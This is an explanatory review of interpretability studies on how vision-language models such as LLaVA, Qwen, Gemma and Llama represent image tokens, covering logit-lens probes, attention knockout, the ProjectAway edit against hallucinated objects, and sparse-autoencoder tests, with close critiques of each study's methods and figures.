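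$$s_l(k) = \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u \in T^-} \mathbf{1}\big\{\mathrm{rank}_l(k,u) > \mathrm{rank}_l(k,\text{correct})\big\}$$

*T⁻* is the set of competing answers. If "brown" ranks 900th in the vocabulary but above eight of the ten other colours, the score is 0.8, because only the competing answers count. VELens averages this score over the image tokens inside the object's box to get one number per layer, then combines these numbers with a logistic regression.

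The table compares VELens with three other probes: a linear classifier on the full hidden states, a probe that uses the highest probability the logit lens assigned to the answer, and a probe that uses attention. Each score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen present attribute above a randomly chosen absent one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

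| Probe | LLaVA: colour | Material | Shape | Qwen: colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELens | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Linear classifier | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Highest logit lens probability | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Attention | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

With LLaVA, VELens beat a classifier that could use every coordinate of the hidden state. Combining all the layers probably helped VELens, since the classifier used one layer at a time. The result also shows that a hidden state whose top word is meaningless can still rank colours sensibly.

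A correct answer also requires finding the object, so a second probe tested for that. The best version measured how strongly the object's name in the question attended to the image tokens inside the object's box. An error counted as "encoded but unused" if both probes were positive, which was true of 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's.

### What the lower bounds assume

Some of those positive results must be mistakes, so the researchers also derived lower bounds. Let μ be the share of errors in which the evidence really is present, and let *M* = 0 mean that the probe finds none. Even if the probe never misses evidence that is present, it must give at least this many negative results:

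$$P(M=0) \ge (1-\mu)\,P(M=0 \mid \text{absent}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(M=0)}{P(M=0 \mid \text{absent})}$$

The denominator is unobservable because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. The researchers instead added noise to the object in each photograph and used the share of negative results on these images. This gave lower bounds of 77.5 percent for LLaVA and 61.0 percent for Qwen.

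The probe gave a negative result on 15.6 percent of LLaVA's errors, so the bound implies that it did so on about 69 percent of the noisy images. If the probe gave a negative result on only half of the ordinary errors where evidence was absent, the bound would fall to 69 percent. If it did so on only one in five, the bound would fall to 22 percent. The conclusion therefore depends on the probe recognising missing evidence at least as well in ordinary errors as in noisy images.

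That assumption could fail because noise hides the whole object, whereas in an ordinary error the model may still recognise the object. For example, an image token on a fire engine might rank "red" highly because the two words often go together, even if the encoder lost the colour. Noise would remove this cue by hiding the fire engine, so the probe would look more reliable than it is.

Disagreements about labels could also inflate the estimate. The researchers grouped similar descriptions to reduce the number of possible answers, and their "triangular" category includes "diamond shaped" and "octagonal". A model that calls a diamond-shaped sign "square" is therefore marked wrong. The probe was trained on the same labels, so it could predict "triangular", and the disagreement would then count as a failure to use visual information. The colour categories are more natural, and the rates were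 high for all three attributes, so label disagreements are unlikely to explain the whole result.

The probe responds to the picture. As the researchers increased the noise on the object from 0 to 90 percent, the share of LLaVA's original errors in which the probe detected evidence fell from 86.5 to 10.4 percent. But the researchers gave the probe the object's box and the answer to test for, as in the readouts that Zhang criticises. "Encoded" therefore means that someone who already knows the object's location and which answer to test for can find the evidence.

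In a final experiment, the researchers tested whether better access to the evidence corrects errors. At every layer, they multiplied attention from the question to the object's image tokens by about 7.4, then rescaled the weights to sum to one. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors with detected evidence and 12 percent of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained. Either insufficient attention to the object is only part of the problem, or the evidence was often weaker than the probe suggested.

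*Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reports a compatible result without using an annotated box. Deeper layers often attend to the relevant part of the picture even when the model's answer is wrong. Highlighting the regions those layers attended to improved accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

### Replacing the image tokens on an object

The encoder mixes information between patches, so what the model uses to identify an object may not be in the tokens that cover it. Neo and colleagues tested this by replacing selected image tokens, before the language model's first layer, with the average image token from 50,000 photographs. This removes what is specific to the picture but keeps the vector in the range the model usually receives.

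The experiment used photographs with few objects, in which the target was small and appeared only once. It included only photographs where the model named the target in the original but not when noise covered it. This excludes cases where the model could guess, say, a keyboard from the desk around it.

The researchers then asked for a description, asked whether the object was in the picture, and asked specific questions such as what was on the bed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong. The average token counts are for LLaVA-1.5 on the first two tasks.

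| Image tokens replaced | Number | LLaVA-1.5: description | Yes or no | Question | LLaVA-Phi: description | Yes or no | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 | 47 | 28 | 42 |
| Object and adjacent | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 | 83 | 86 | 96 |
| Object and two patches around | 60 | 77 | 64 | 92 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Chosen by gradients | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 | 61 | 27 | 57 |
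| Chosen by gradients | 250 | 77 | 69 | 98 | 92 | 90 | 98 |
| Random | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 250 | 24 | 0 | 17 | 21 | 2 | 15 |

The gradient method estimates how much each image token contributes to a "yes" answer about the object. Replacing the 40 tokens with the highest estimates did less damage than replacing about 33 tokens on and next to the object. Both replacements did far more damage than replacing the register tokens.

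Replacing only the tokens on the object left most of LLaVA-1.5's answers correct. Replacing the adjacent tokens as well more than doubled the drop in accuracy, so those tokens also hold information about what the object is. This is probably because CLIP spreads information between neighbouring patches, although an imprecise outline of the object could have a similar effect.

The information is also redundant. Replacing a random 250 of the 576 tokens should remove about 43 percent of those on the object, but it changed none of LLaVA-1.5's yes-or-no answers. Redundancy may partly explain why the gradient method did less damage. If that method chose tokens scattered around the object, their neighbours could still supply the same information.

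Neo and colleagues' filtered dataset has 4,318 photographs, but the LLaVA-1.5 percentages seem to come from a much smaller sample. The object and gradient results for descriptions and yes-or-no answers are all multiples of 1/39. With 39 cases, the 72 percent figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. LLaVA-Phi provides firmer evidence. Its yes-or-no percentages fit a total of 488 cases, and the contrast is larger, at 86 percent for the object and adjacent tokens versus 27 percent for the gradient method.

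### Blocking attention to find the route

Neo and colleagues replaced the tokens before the first layer, so their experiment shows that the answer depends on those tokens but doesn't show how their information reaches it. To trace the route, they used attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues (2023) developed for text. It sets chosen entries of the attention mask to −∞, so that one position can't receive information directly from another. For example, if the answer position gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens, blocking the first changes the others to 0.6 and 0.4, because the weights must still sum to one.

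Blocking a connection in one layer may have no effect if the same information passes in the next layer, so the researchers blocked connections in about ten consecutive layers at a time. They tested LLaVA-1.5 on their 100 questions about specific objects. A value of 1.00 means performance did not change.

| Blocked connection | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
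| Object to answer position | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens to answer position | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All other image tokens to answer position | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Other image tokens to last row of the image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Blocking the object's tokens and those next to them did the most damage in layers 15 to 24. Neo and colleagues conclude that the model takes object information directly from the image tokens in the middle to late layers. The other image tokens mattered most in the first ten layers, which they interpret as the model using context early.

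Much of the information in the object tokens must reach the answer position through other tokens, either later image patches or the words of the question. The model kept 67 percent of its performance when the object tokens and adjacent tokens were cut off from the answer position at every layer, but replacing the same tokens before the first layer broke 87 percent of the answers to these questions.

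Blocking attention to image tokens, as knockout does, also increases the weight of everything else, which could itself disturb the answer. Zhang avoided this problem by rearranging selected heads' attention to the other image while keeping its total constant. In tests with exact copies or two views of the same scene, accuracy fell by 15 to 32 points, compared with at most 7 for control heads. The answers in those tests therefore depended on where the heads attended as well as on how much attention the image received.

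### Does the model summarise the image first?

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) describe a different route in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They studied how LLaVA and a multimodal version of the language model Phi-2 answer factual questions about pictures, such as which city a building is in.

They first changed the question so that it no longer depended on the picture, for example by replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" for a photograph of the Space Needle. The probability of the original answer, "Seattle", then fell. Next, they copied internal activations from the original run into the changed one and measured how much of that probability returned:

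$$\text{effect} = P_{restored}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{changed}(\text{Seattle})$$

In LLaVA, the feed-forward sublayers in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effects. In the underlying language model, answering text versions of such questions, the largest effects were in layers 4 to 7. Basu and colleagues conclude that LLaVA retrieves facts earlier when the question involves an image. But the experiment changed the question's wording, so copying early activations may partly restore the meaning of "this building". The result doesn't by itself show that the model has identified the Space Needle by layer 4.

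They also measured how much each image token contributed, through attention, to the words in the question that refer to the picture. In the first layer, most of the contribution came from a consistent group of about 36 tokens near the end of the image. Attention in the middle layers then carried information from those words to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

The last row of Neo and colleagues' table tests one version of this idea, in which the language model gathers a summary in the last row of image tokens. Blocking attention into those tokens had no effect, which is good evidence that their questions don't require such a summary. But the result doesn't address most of Basu and colleagues' account.

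The last row of LLaVA-1.5's grid has only 24 tokens, so about 12 of the 36 lie in the row above. More importantly, CLIP could already have put information about the whole picture into those late tokens, and blocking attention inside the language model can't remove it. A more direct test would be to replace the 36 tokens with average ones, or to block the question tokens from attending to them.

Neo and colleagues also did not block the route from the object to the words of the question. The performance that remained after their knockouts is consistent with information taking this route. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found in *What's in the Image?* that models store information about the whole image at the positions of the user's request, such as "describe the image", which is also consistent with such a route.

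Basu and colleagues' evidence for the late tokens is also weak in one respect, because it measures the size of a contribution but not how the answer changes without it. Fan and colleagues found that some image tokens attract a lot of attention even though the model performs equally well when researchers delete them. The 36 tokens could include some of these.

The two groups also studied different tasks. *Too Late to Recall*, by Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, argues that to answer a factual question about a picture, the model has to form a representation of the building before it can recall the city. Naming an object on a bed requires only the first of these steps. Both groups could therefore be right about the tasks they studied, and the words of the question may matter more when the model has to recall a fact.

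### Removing an object from the image tokens

If the model uses object information in its image tokens, editing those tokens should change which objects it mentions. In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) tried to stop LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. InstructBLIP-7B has a frozen encoder and language model.

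To detect such hallucinations, they applied the logit lens to every image token at every layer and kept the highest probability it gave the object's name:

$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\ \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U^{T} h_i^{l}\big)_o$$

This score, called the model's internal confidence in the object, separated real from hallucinated objects better than the probability the model gave the word when it wrote the caption. Mean average precision was 22 percent higher with LLaVA and 47 percent higher with InstructBLIP. Mapped back onto LLaVA's patches, the same scores outlined objects better than the model's attention did. This fits Neo and colleagues' finding that object information stays close to the object.

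To remove an object, Jiang and colleagues took the hidden state *t* that the language model produced for its name and subtracted that direction from every image token *k* that pointed partly towards it:

$$k' = k - \alpha\,\frac{k \cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t \qquad \text{if } k \cdot t > 0$$

With *k* = (3, 4), *t* = (1, 0) and α = 1, the result is (0, 4), which has no component in the object's direction. But the method, called ProjectAway, uses α = 3.5 for LLaVA, which gives (−7.5, 4). The edited token points away from the object more strongly than the original pointed towards it. ProjectAway therefore does more than erase the object's direction, so its success doesn't show that erasure alone would be enough.

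When Jiang and colleagues edited one object at a time, LLaVA stopped mentioning 86.0 percent of the hallucinated objects but only 6.9 percent of the real ones. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 83.3 and 16.2 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to hallucinated objects being only weakly present in the image tokens. The models may instead have been less certain about mentioning these objects, so many other small disturbances would also have removed them. Testing edits of equal size in random directions would help separate these explanations.

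This experiment used human annotations to identify hallucinations. For practical use, the researchers instead edited out any mentioned object whose internal confidence was below a threshold. They counted the hallucinated objects in captions for 500 photographs.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 532 | 512 |
| Nucleus sampling | 618 | 508 |
| Beam search | 583 | 564 |
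| OPERA | 462 | 472 |
| Beam search with ProjectAway | 444 | 419 |

Beam search, which compares several possible captions while generating text, is the fairest baseline because ProjectAway used it too. ProjectAway reduced hallucinations by 23.8 percent for LLaVA and 25.7 percent for InstructBLIP compared with beam search. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, produced fewer hallucinations than beam search in both models, so ProjectAway's reductions compared with greedy decoding were smaller, at about 17 percent for LLaVA and 18 percent for InstructBLIP. OPERA, an earlier method that penalises certain attention patterns, came within 4 percent of ProjectAway's hallucination count for LLaVA.

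The captions did not improve simply because they mentioned fewer things. Hallucinations also fell as a share of all mentioned objects, from 15.0 to 12.2 percent for LLaVA. (The paper's table appears to give this figure under the wrong heading, judging by the values in its other table.)

For LLaVA, the edit worked best at layer 19, within the range where Neo and colleagues' knockouts did the most damage. Both experiments suggest that this model still takes object information from its image tokens well past the middle of the network. For InstructBLIP, the edit worked best at the first layer, so the best depth varies by model.

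Later results give less support for using internal confidence as a general test for hallucinations. When Phukan and colleagues compared the logit lens with output probability on Qwen2-VL-7B, the logit lens did worse on all seven question types. Jiang and colleagues had tested only whether objects were present, so a method that works for a hallucinated chair may fail for a wrong colour or action.

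*Encoded but Unused* also tested internal confidence, using only the image tokens in the relevant region. Internal confidence detected colours and materials moderately well, with an AUC of about 0.8. But it was close to chance at distinguishing the region containing an object from the rest of the picture, with an AUC of 0.53 for LLaVA and 0.58 for Qwen. This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' detection results, which compared objects that were in the photograph with objects that weren't. The low AUCs do show a weakness of scoring by the maximum probability across tokens and layers. A single high value determines the score, and the larger region outside an object has more chances to produce a misleading one.

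## Do dictionaries trained on text represent image tokens well?

Lenses, probes and edits each deal with part of an image token, such as its nearest words, one property or one object's direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to rebuild the whole vector, and whatever it misses counts as error. If an SAE trained only on text could accurately rebuild image tokens from a few features whose labels fit the picture, that would be good evidence that the language model represents images with the same features it uses for text.

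### Three measures

The test passes every image token of a picture, as it stands after layer *l*, through the SAE for that layer. Let *N* be the number of image tokens, *M* the number of features in the dictionary, $f_l(h)$ the list of feature strengths for a hidden state *h*, and $\mathrm{SAE}_l(h)$ its reconstruction. The reconstruction error and the share of active features are

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|h_i^l - \mathrm{SAE}_l(h_i^l)\big\|_2^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|f_l(h_i^l)\big\|_0$$

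Papers usually call $S_l$ "sparsity", although a higher value means that the token is less sparse.

The third measure is the matching rate, which uses the feature labels. For each picture *I* in a dataset *D*, the researcher finds the three strongest features across all image tokens. A judge model then receives the picture and the three labels:

$$R_l = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{I\in D}\mathbf{1}\big\{\text{at least one of the three labels names something visible in } I\big\}$$

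SAEs do not rebuild text perfectly either, so the error and the share of active features mean little without the same measurements on text.

### Image tokens in a frozen Gemma model

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) applied all three measures to their frozen combination of CLIP and Gemma-2-2b-it, a small 26-layer language model. They trained the linear projector on the LLaVA-1.5 training data. Each picture became 256 image tokens at the start of the prompt.

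The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope. The researchers measured the error and the share of active features on 5,000 examples from the fine-tuning data, and the matching rate on 1,000 examples with GPT-4o as the judge. To exclude features that respond to almost everything, they removed any that were active on more than 5 percent of the pictures or more than 0.5 percent of the text used to write the labels before choosing the top three.

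For comparison, they turned each example into a text prompt that began with "Consider the following information:", followed by the correct answer and then the question. This gave the language model the relevant visual information in words instead of an image.

All three measures converged at around layer 18. In earlier layers, image tokens had high reconstruction error and many active features, and the labels rarely matched the image. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual information is misaligned with the language model's features in the early layers and fully mapped onto those features by the middle-to-late layers. They suggest that the vision encoder's output may naturally suit later layers better than the early layers that receive it.

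Gemma Scope trained these dictionaries on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, not the instruction-tuned version used here, but the mismatch probably matters little. When Gemma Scope replaced hidden states of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with SAE reconstructions, dictionaries trained on the base model harmed its predictions almost as little as dictionaries trained on the tuned model. The text comparison also used the tuned model, so any mismatch affected both the image and text results.

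Token position may complicate the comparison. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error on text starts close to zero, rises quickly over the first few tokens and then levels off gradually. The text-only prompts were probably much shorter than 256 tokens, which would give them a small advantage over the image tokens. Venhoff and colleagues also measured the text that followed the image in the ordinary prompts, and this text had no such advantage.

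The model was also fairly weak, scoring 39.6 percent on GQA, a test of questions about photographs, compared with 62.0 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A better projector, or a language model trained on images, might produce image tokens that fit the dictionary earlier.

### Gemma repeats the pattern, but Llama does not

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on three language models in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. They mainly studied VISTA, a training method that pushes image tokens towards a text-trained dictionary, but they also trained ordinary models as baselines. The baselines used the same two-stage procedure as Venhoff and colleagues, with a linear projector between frozen networks.

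They tried three vision encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, which was trained to predict the features of hidden parts of an image. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they used Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 features. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used dictionaries from Llama Scope, a similar collection, with eight times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions.

Both Gemma models showed the same pattern as before. Image tokens from DINOv2 had high error and many active features in the early layers, and approached the values for text only near the end of the network. The matching rate also rose with depth, and for Gemma 2 2B it rose with all three encoders.

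In Llama, image tokens had a high reconstruction error, many active features and a low matching rate at every layer. Kravets and colleagues conclude that late alignment is not a general property of language models, and that Llama's internal space is harder for a projector to target without guidance.

These baselines, including the Llama ones, could still answer questions about pictures. The table gives their accuracy on GQA and on POPE, which tests whether a named object is present.

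| Language model | Fit with the text dictionary | GQA, CLIP (%) | GQA, DINOv2 (%) | POPE, CLIP (%) | POPE, DINOv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Only in late layers | 43.0 | 43.5 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Only in late layers | 49.6 | 47.4 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | At no layer | 41.3 | 41.0 | 76.3 | 76.6 |

With DINOv2, Llama did as well on POPE as Gemma 2 2B and only slightly worse on GQA. A language model can evidently use image tokens that a text-trained dictionary represents badly. The poor fit may be due to the dictionary, or the useful information may be a small part of each vector that hardly affects the reconstruction error.

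The table also suggests that a poorly trained projector could explain Llama's result, since a language model with eight billion parameters should normally do better than one with two billion. The two families also have different dictionaries, trained by different groups. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could train several projectors for each language model and test whether the projectors that give better answers also produce image tokens that fit the dictionary better.

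### Ten times the length, a hundred times the error

The reconstruction error depends on the length of a vector as well as on how well the dictionary represents it. Suppose a text token has length 10 and its reconstruction misses by a vector of length 3. The squared error is 9, or 9 percent of the token's squared length. For an image token of length 100 whose reconstruction misses by 30, the relative error is also 9 percent, but the squared error is 900. For any scale factor *c*,

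$$\|c\,h - c\,\hat{h}\|_2^2 = c^2\,\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2$$

so a token with ten times the length has a hundred times the squared error. If the SAE rebuilt the image token far better than the text token, with a relative error of only 1 percent, its squared error would still be 100. On a graph of $E_l$, the image token would appear to fit about eleven times worse.

Ratios of this size are normal. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) measured lengths of about 10 to 1,000 for image tokens on COCO photographs, and about 0.3 to 1 for text tokens. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) found that some projectors reduce the gap considerably, but a substantial gap remains after the projector in every model it analysed.

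The difference in norm between image and text tokens can also change with depth. According to *HiViS* (2025), image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B have much larger norms than text tokens in the early layers, but roughly equal ones by the final layers. This could make the error curves for images and text converge even if the dictionary fits no better. Suppose image tokens have a norm of 100 at every layer, while the norm of text tokens grows from 10 at layer 2 to 90 at layer 20. If the squared error is always 9 percent of the squared norm, it is 900 for images and 9 for text at layer 2, and 900 and 729 at layer 20.

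Kravets and colleagues interpret the gap between the two curves as a measure of alignment, so this possibility bears directly on their results. It explains less of Venhoff and colleagues' findings, because they report that the error on image tokens itself fell, which requires either a better fit or shorter image token vectors. Neither study's error formula corrects for vector length.

A longer token vector can also activate more features. Suppose four features have a threshold of 2, and a token gives them values of 6, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3, so only one is active. If the vector is ten times longer and the encoder's constant term is small, the values become 60, 15, 5 and 3, and all four are active. The token looks four times as dense, although its direction hasn't changed.

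When Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries, they divided all hidden states at a given layer by one constant, so that their average squared length was 1. They then built this constant into the dictionaries' weights so that users wouldn't need to rescale hidden states themselves. They left out special tokens, such as the one that opens every sequence. For the extra dictionaries trained on the instruction-tuned model, they also left out the fixed opening of the user's turn, partly because the hidden states of those tokens were much longer than the rest. Very long vectors are therefore unlike most of what the dictionaries learned from, even when they come from text.

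### Length may explain part of Llama's result

Krojer and colleagues found some of their image tokens with the largest norms in models with LLaMA3-8B, a close relative of the language model that Kravets and colleagues tested. If the image tokens in the new Llama baseline had similarly large norms, they would have a very high squared error and activate many features, as Kravets and colleagues observed.

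The length of the image tokens could explain the bad scores in two ways. The dictionary may represent the tokens' directions well, so that only their length makes the scores bad. Or the length may affect the model itself, by keeping the tokens from turning towards the directions that text uses.

To help tell these apart, a researcher could shrink each image token to the typical length of a text token at that layer before passing it to the SAE. The language model rescales hidden states anyway, so this would discard little that it uses. If the image scores for Llama then matched those for text, the problem would lie in the measurement. If they stayed bad, the directions would be unfamiliar to the SAE too.

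The low matching rate is some evidence that image tokens point in unfamiliar directions, because multiplying a single token by a constant has little effect on which of its features is strongest. But the matching rate compares features across all image tokens, so a few tokens with very large norms and uninformative content could supply all three of the strongest features and keep those from a token covering the dog out of the list. The frequency filter that Venhoff and colleagues used should remove many such features, since they would recur in most pictures, but Kravets and colleagues describe no such filter.

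### Which relative error?

After correcting for length, researchers still have to choose what to divide the error by. They can use the tokens' average squared length or their variance; dividing by the variance gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). The two choices can give completely different results when image tokens share a large component.

Suppose every image token is the sum of a shared vector of length 100 and a perpendicular part of length 10 that varies with the picture. The tokens' average squared length is 10,100 and their variance is 100. The table compares two hypothetical dictionaries.

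| What the dictionary rebuilds | Squared error | Error divided by squared length | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the part that varies | 10,000 | 99% | 100 |
| Only the shared vector | 100 | 1% | 1 |

The top-row dictionary scores very poorly on both measures, even though it captures everything that distinguishes one picture from another. The bottom-row dictionary captures nothing about the picture, yet its error is only 1 percent of the squared length. FVU correctly shows that this second dictionary does no better than guessing the average.

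A text-trained dictionary may fail on image tokens mainly because of the modality gap, an offset from text tokens that all image tokens share. Subtracting the average image token and adding the average text token before applying the dictionary would remove this offset. If the dictionary then represented image tokens much better, that would mean it already contained most of the right directions.

### Good reconstruction can come from many weak features

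A dictionary can reconstruct an image token's hidden state accurately without describing it usefully. Suppose the hidden state has 100 coordinates, each equal to 1, and the dictionary has one feature per coordinate, for unrelated topics such as cooking, tax law and football. Using all 100 features reconstructs the hidden state perfectly, but each feature accounts for only 1 percent of its squared length, so no short list of labels describes it.

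Real dictionaries have many more features than the hidden state has dimensions, which gives them even more ways to assemble an unfamiliar vector from small pieces. The share of active features helps show when this is happening. In one test, Kravets and colleagues report a share of 0.0048 for text tokens, or about 79 active features per token in a dictionary of 16,384. An image token with the same reconstruction error but 800 active features would be a much worse fit, because the dictionary would need about ten times as many features to rebuild it.

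Even if image tokens matched text tokens on both measures, we still wouldn't know what their active features mean. An SAE might accurately reconstruct an image token from a picture of a dog using 79 features that respond to recipes and contracts. The averages can also hide differences between tokens. An average of 79 active features could mean that half the image tokens had 10 and the other half had 148.

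The argument that image tokens become text-like relies heavily on the matching rate, because the error and the number of active features both depend on length.

### What a matching label proves

The matching rate is a lenient test. With 256 image tokens and 16,384 features, a picture has about 4.2 million activation values at each layer. The test uses the labels of only three and counts a match if at least one fits. A picture can pass when a single image token activates a relevant feature, even if the other 255 activate nothing meaningful. With Gemma 2 2B, Kravets and colleagues found that the strongest activations in a picture came from only about five image tokens across all layers with CLIP, and about nine with DINOv2.

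The label also doesn't have to match what is at the token's location. If a token covering part of a wall activates a feature for cats, and there is a cat elsewhere in the picture, the picture still counts as a match.

As with LatentLens, some matches will be accidental. Kravets and colleagues report that their training method roughly tripled the average matching rate of Gemma 2 2B with DINOv2, and they give a rate of 0.63 for a model trained this way, so the ordinary model's average was probably about 0.2. Chance alone would produce that rate if each of the three labels independently had a 7 percent chance of fitting.

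The rise in later layers is better evidence than the average, because the test stays the same while the score changes. But the features also change between layers. If later layers have more features for broad topics such as animals or buildings, random labels from those layers will fit more pictures. A test with shuffled pictures would measure the chance rate at each layer, but neither study reports one. The text-only prompts that Venhoff and colleagues used only provide a baseline for when the information is present in words.

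The test can also be too strict. A filter that removes features active on more than 5 percent of pictures may remove a feature for people, which would correctly describe many photographs. Labels can also be wrong or too narrow, because they summarise the text on which a feature is active. The rates from the two studies are not directly comparable, since Kravets and colleagues used a different judge, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

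### A cloud in the sky and cloud computing

A smaller experiment shows how a sensible feature can have the wrong label. In a forum post they describe as a work in progress, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues applied text-trained SAEs to LLaVA-Gemma-2B, a LLaVA-style model built on first-generation Gemma. The SAEs came from the original Gemma 2B and had 16,384 features.

The test used 100 pictures from each of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a set of very small images. The researchers removed any feature that occurred more than 1,000 times across the dataset, then listed the most frequent remaining features in each category. The table gives the top feature for two categories and the number of pictures in which it occurred.

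| Layer | Dolphin | Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Possessive pronouns (4) |
| 6 | The book title *The Blue Zones* (25) | Weather conditions (24) |
| 10 | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Aerial activities and operations (62) |
| 12 | Oceanic fauna and their habitats (77) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

As in the other Gemma models, the labels fit better in deeper layers. The second most common feature for clouds at layer 12, found in 89 pictures, had a label about cloud computing and infrastructure. The feature may respond to the concept or word "cloud", and may have this label because the word was common in text about computing. A strict judge would still reject the label for a photograph of the sky. With a dictionary trained on an instruction-tuned model, the top feature at the same layer was labelled "The word 'cloud'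 in various contexts".

Some features distinguished a category without describing it. At layer 10, a feature labelled as character names and storytelling, which have no obvious connection with skyscrapers, occurred in 62 of the 100 skyscraper pictures. The filter kept only features that occurred in at most 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures, or an average of at most 10 per category, so this feature was at least six times as common for skyscrapers as for the average category.

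### Classifying pictures with text features

Chen and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a picture's category from the features. They summed each feature's activation across the image tokens and trained a linear classifier on the totals. In some versions they kept only the strongest features or recorded only whether each feature was active.

The researchers measured performance with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results, with a maximum of 1. They report 0.83 for LLaVA, apparently the best result with SAE features, and 0.85 for the model's own vision encoder. A classifier using only the hidden state at the marker after the image scored 0.48. Features from layer 10 worked better than those from layers 6 and 17. The researchers conclude that text-trained features generalise well to images and recover nearly all of the encoder's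 performance.

The result shows that the SAE's features keep most of the information needed to tell the categories apart. It is only weak evidence that the dictionary represents images meaningfully, because the classifier never uses the features' labels. It can learn to predict "skyscraper" from a feature labelled "storytelling" as easily as from one labelled "buildings". Even a random dictionary might do well, since 16,384 random features of a hidden state with 2,048 numbers can preserve a lot of information. An SAE with random weights would be a useful control.

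The comparison with the score of 0.48 is also uneven because the SAE features came from 576 image tokens, while that baseline used one position. A classifier trained on the average of the 576 hidden states would show more clearly what the dictionary adds.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, extended the classification test to PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model built on Gemma 2. They passed hidden states from pairs of images and text through Gemma Scope SAEs, and classified pictures from CIFAR-100 and from collections of flowers and Indian dishes. For a sequence of *n* tokens with feature strengths $f_t$, they added the strengths and then replaced each total with a 1 or a 0:

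$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{n} f_t, \qquad F_{bin}[j] = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } F[j] > 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This version gave the best results overall, as it had in the tests on text. Gallifant and colleagues call the image experiment preliminary and say it needs a more comprehensive study. Because the hidden states came from pairs of images and text, the classifier may also have used text positions that contained information from the image. The paper repeats the feature lists from LLaVA-Gemma, so these count as one experiment, not two independent ones.

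Both classification studies used language models from the Gemma family, so they don't help explain the result for Llama. Gallifant and colleagues chose Gemma 2 because it was the only family with publicly available dictionaries that matched across several model sizes.

### Putting the reconstruction back

A stricter test is to replace the image tokens with their reconstructions and let the model continue. If the answers stay the same, the dictionary has kept what the model needs, whatever the size of the error. If they get worse, the dictionary has lost something important. Lieberum and colleagues use this as their main test on text, where they measure how much the replacement increases the model's prediction loss:

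$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(\text{with } \hat{h}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{with } h)$$

A reconstruction can look worse by FVU than by the change in loss, as it did when dictionaries trained on the base Gemma model rebuilt hidden states of the instruction-tuned one. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries missed some chat-specific features that had little effect on the next word. A text-trained dictionary might similarly miss parts of an image token that the language model never uses.

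*Line of Sight* (2025) shows that the test works on image tokens. Replacing all the image tokens at one layer with SAE reconstructions reduced accuracy on visual questions only slightly. However, these SAEs were trained on images and text together, so the result doesn't show how a text-trained dictionary would perform. When the researchers replaced the text tokens as well, accuracy fell almost to chance. They suspect that the multiple-choice questions differed too much from the captions and simple instructions in the SAEs' training data. If so, a dictionary can fail badly even on text that is unlike its training data.

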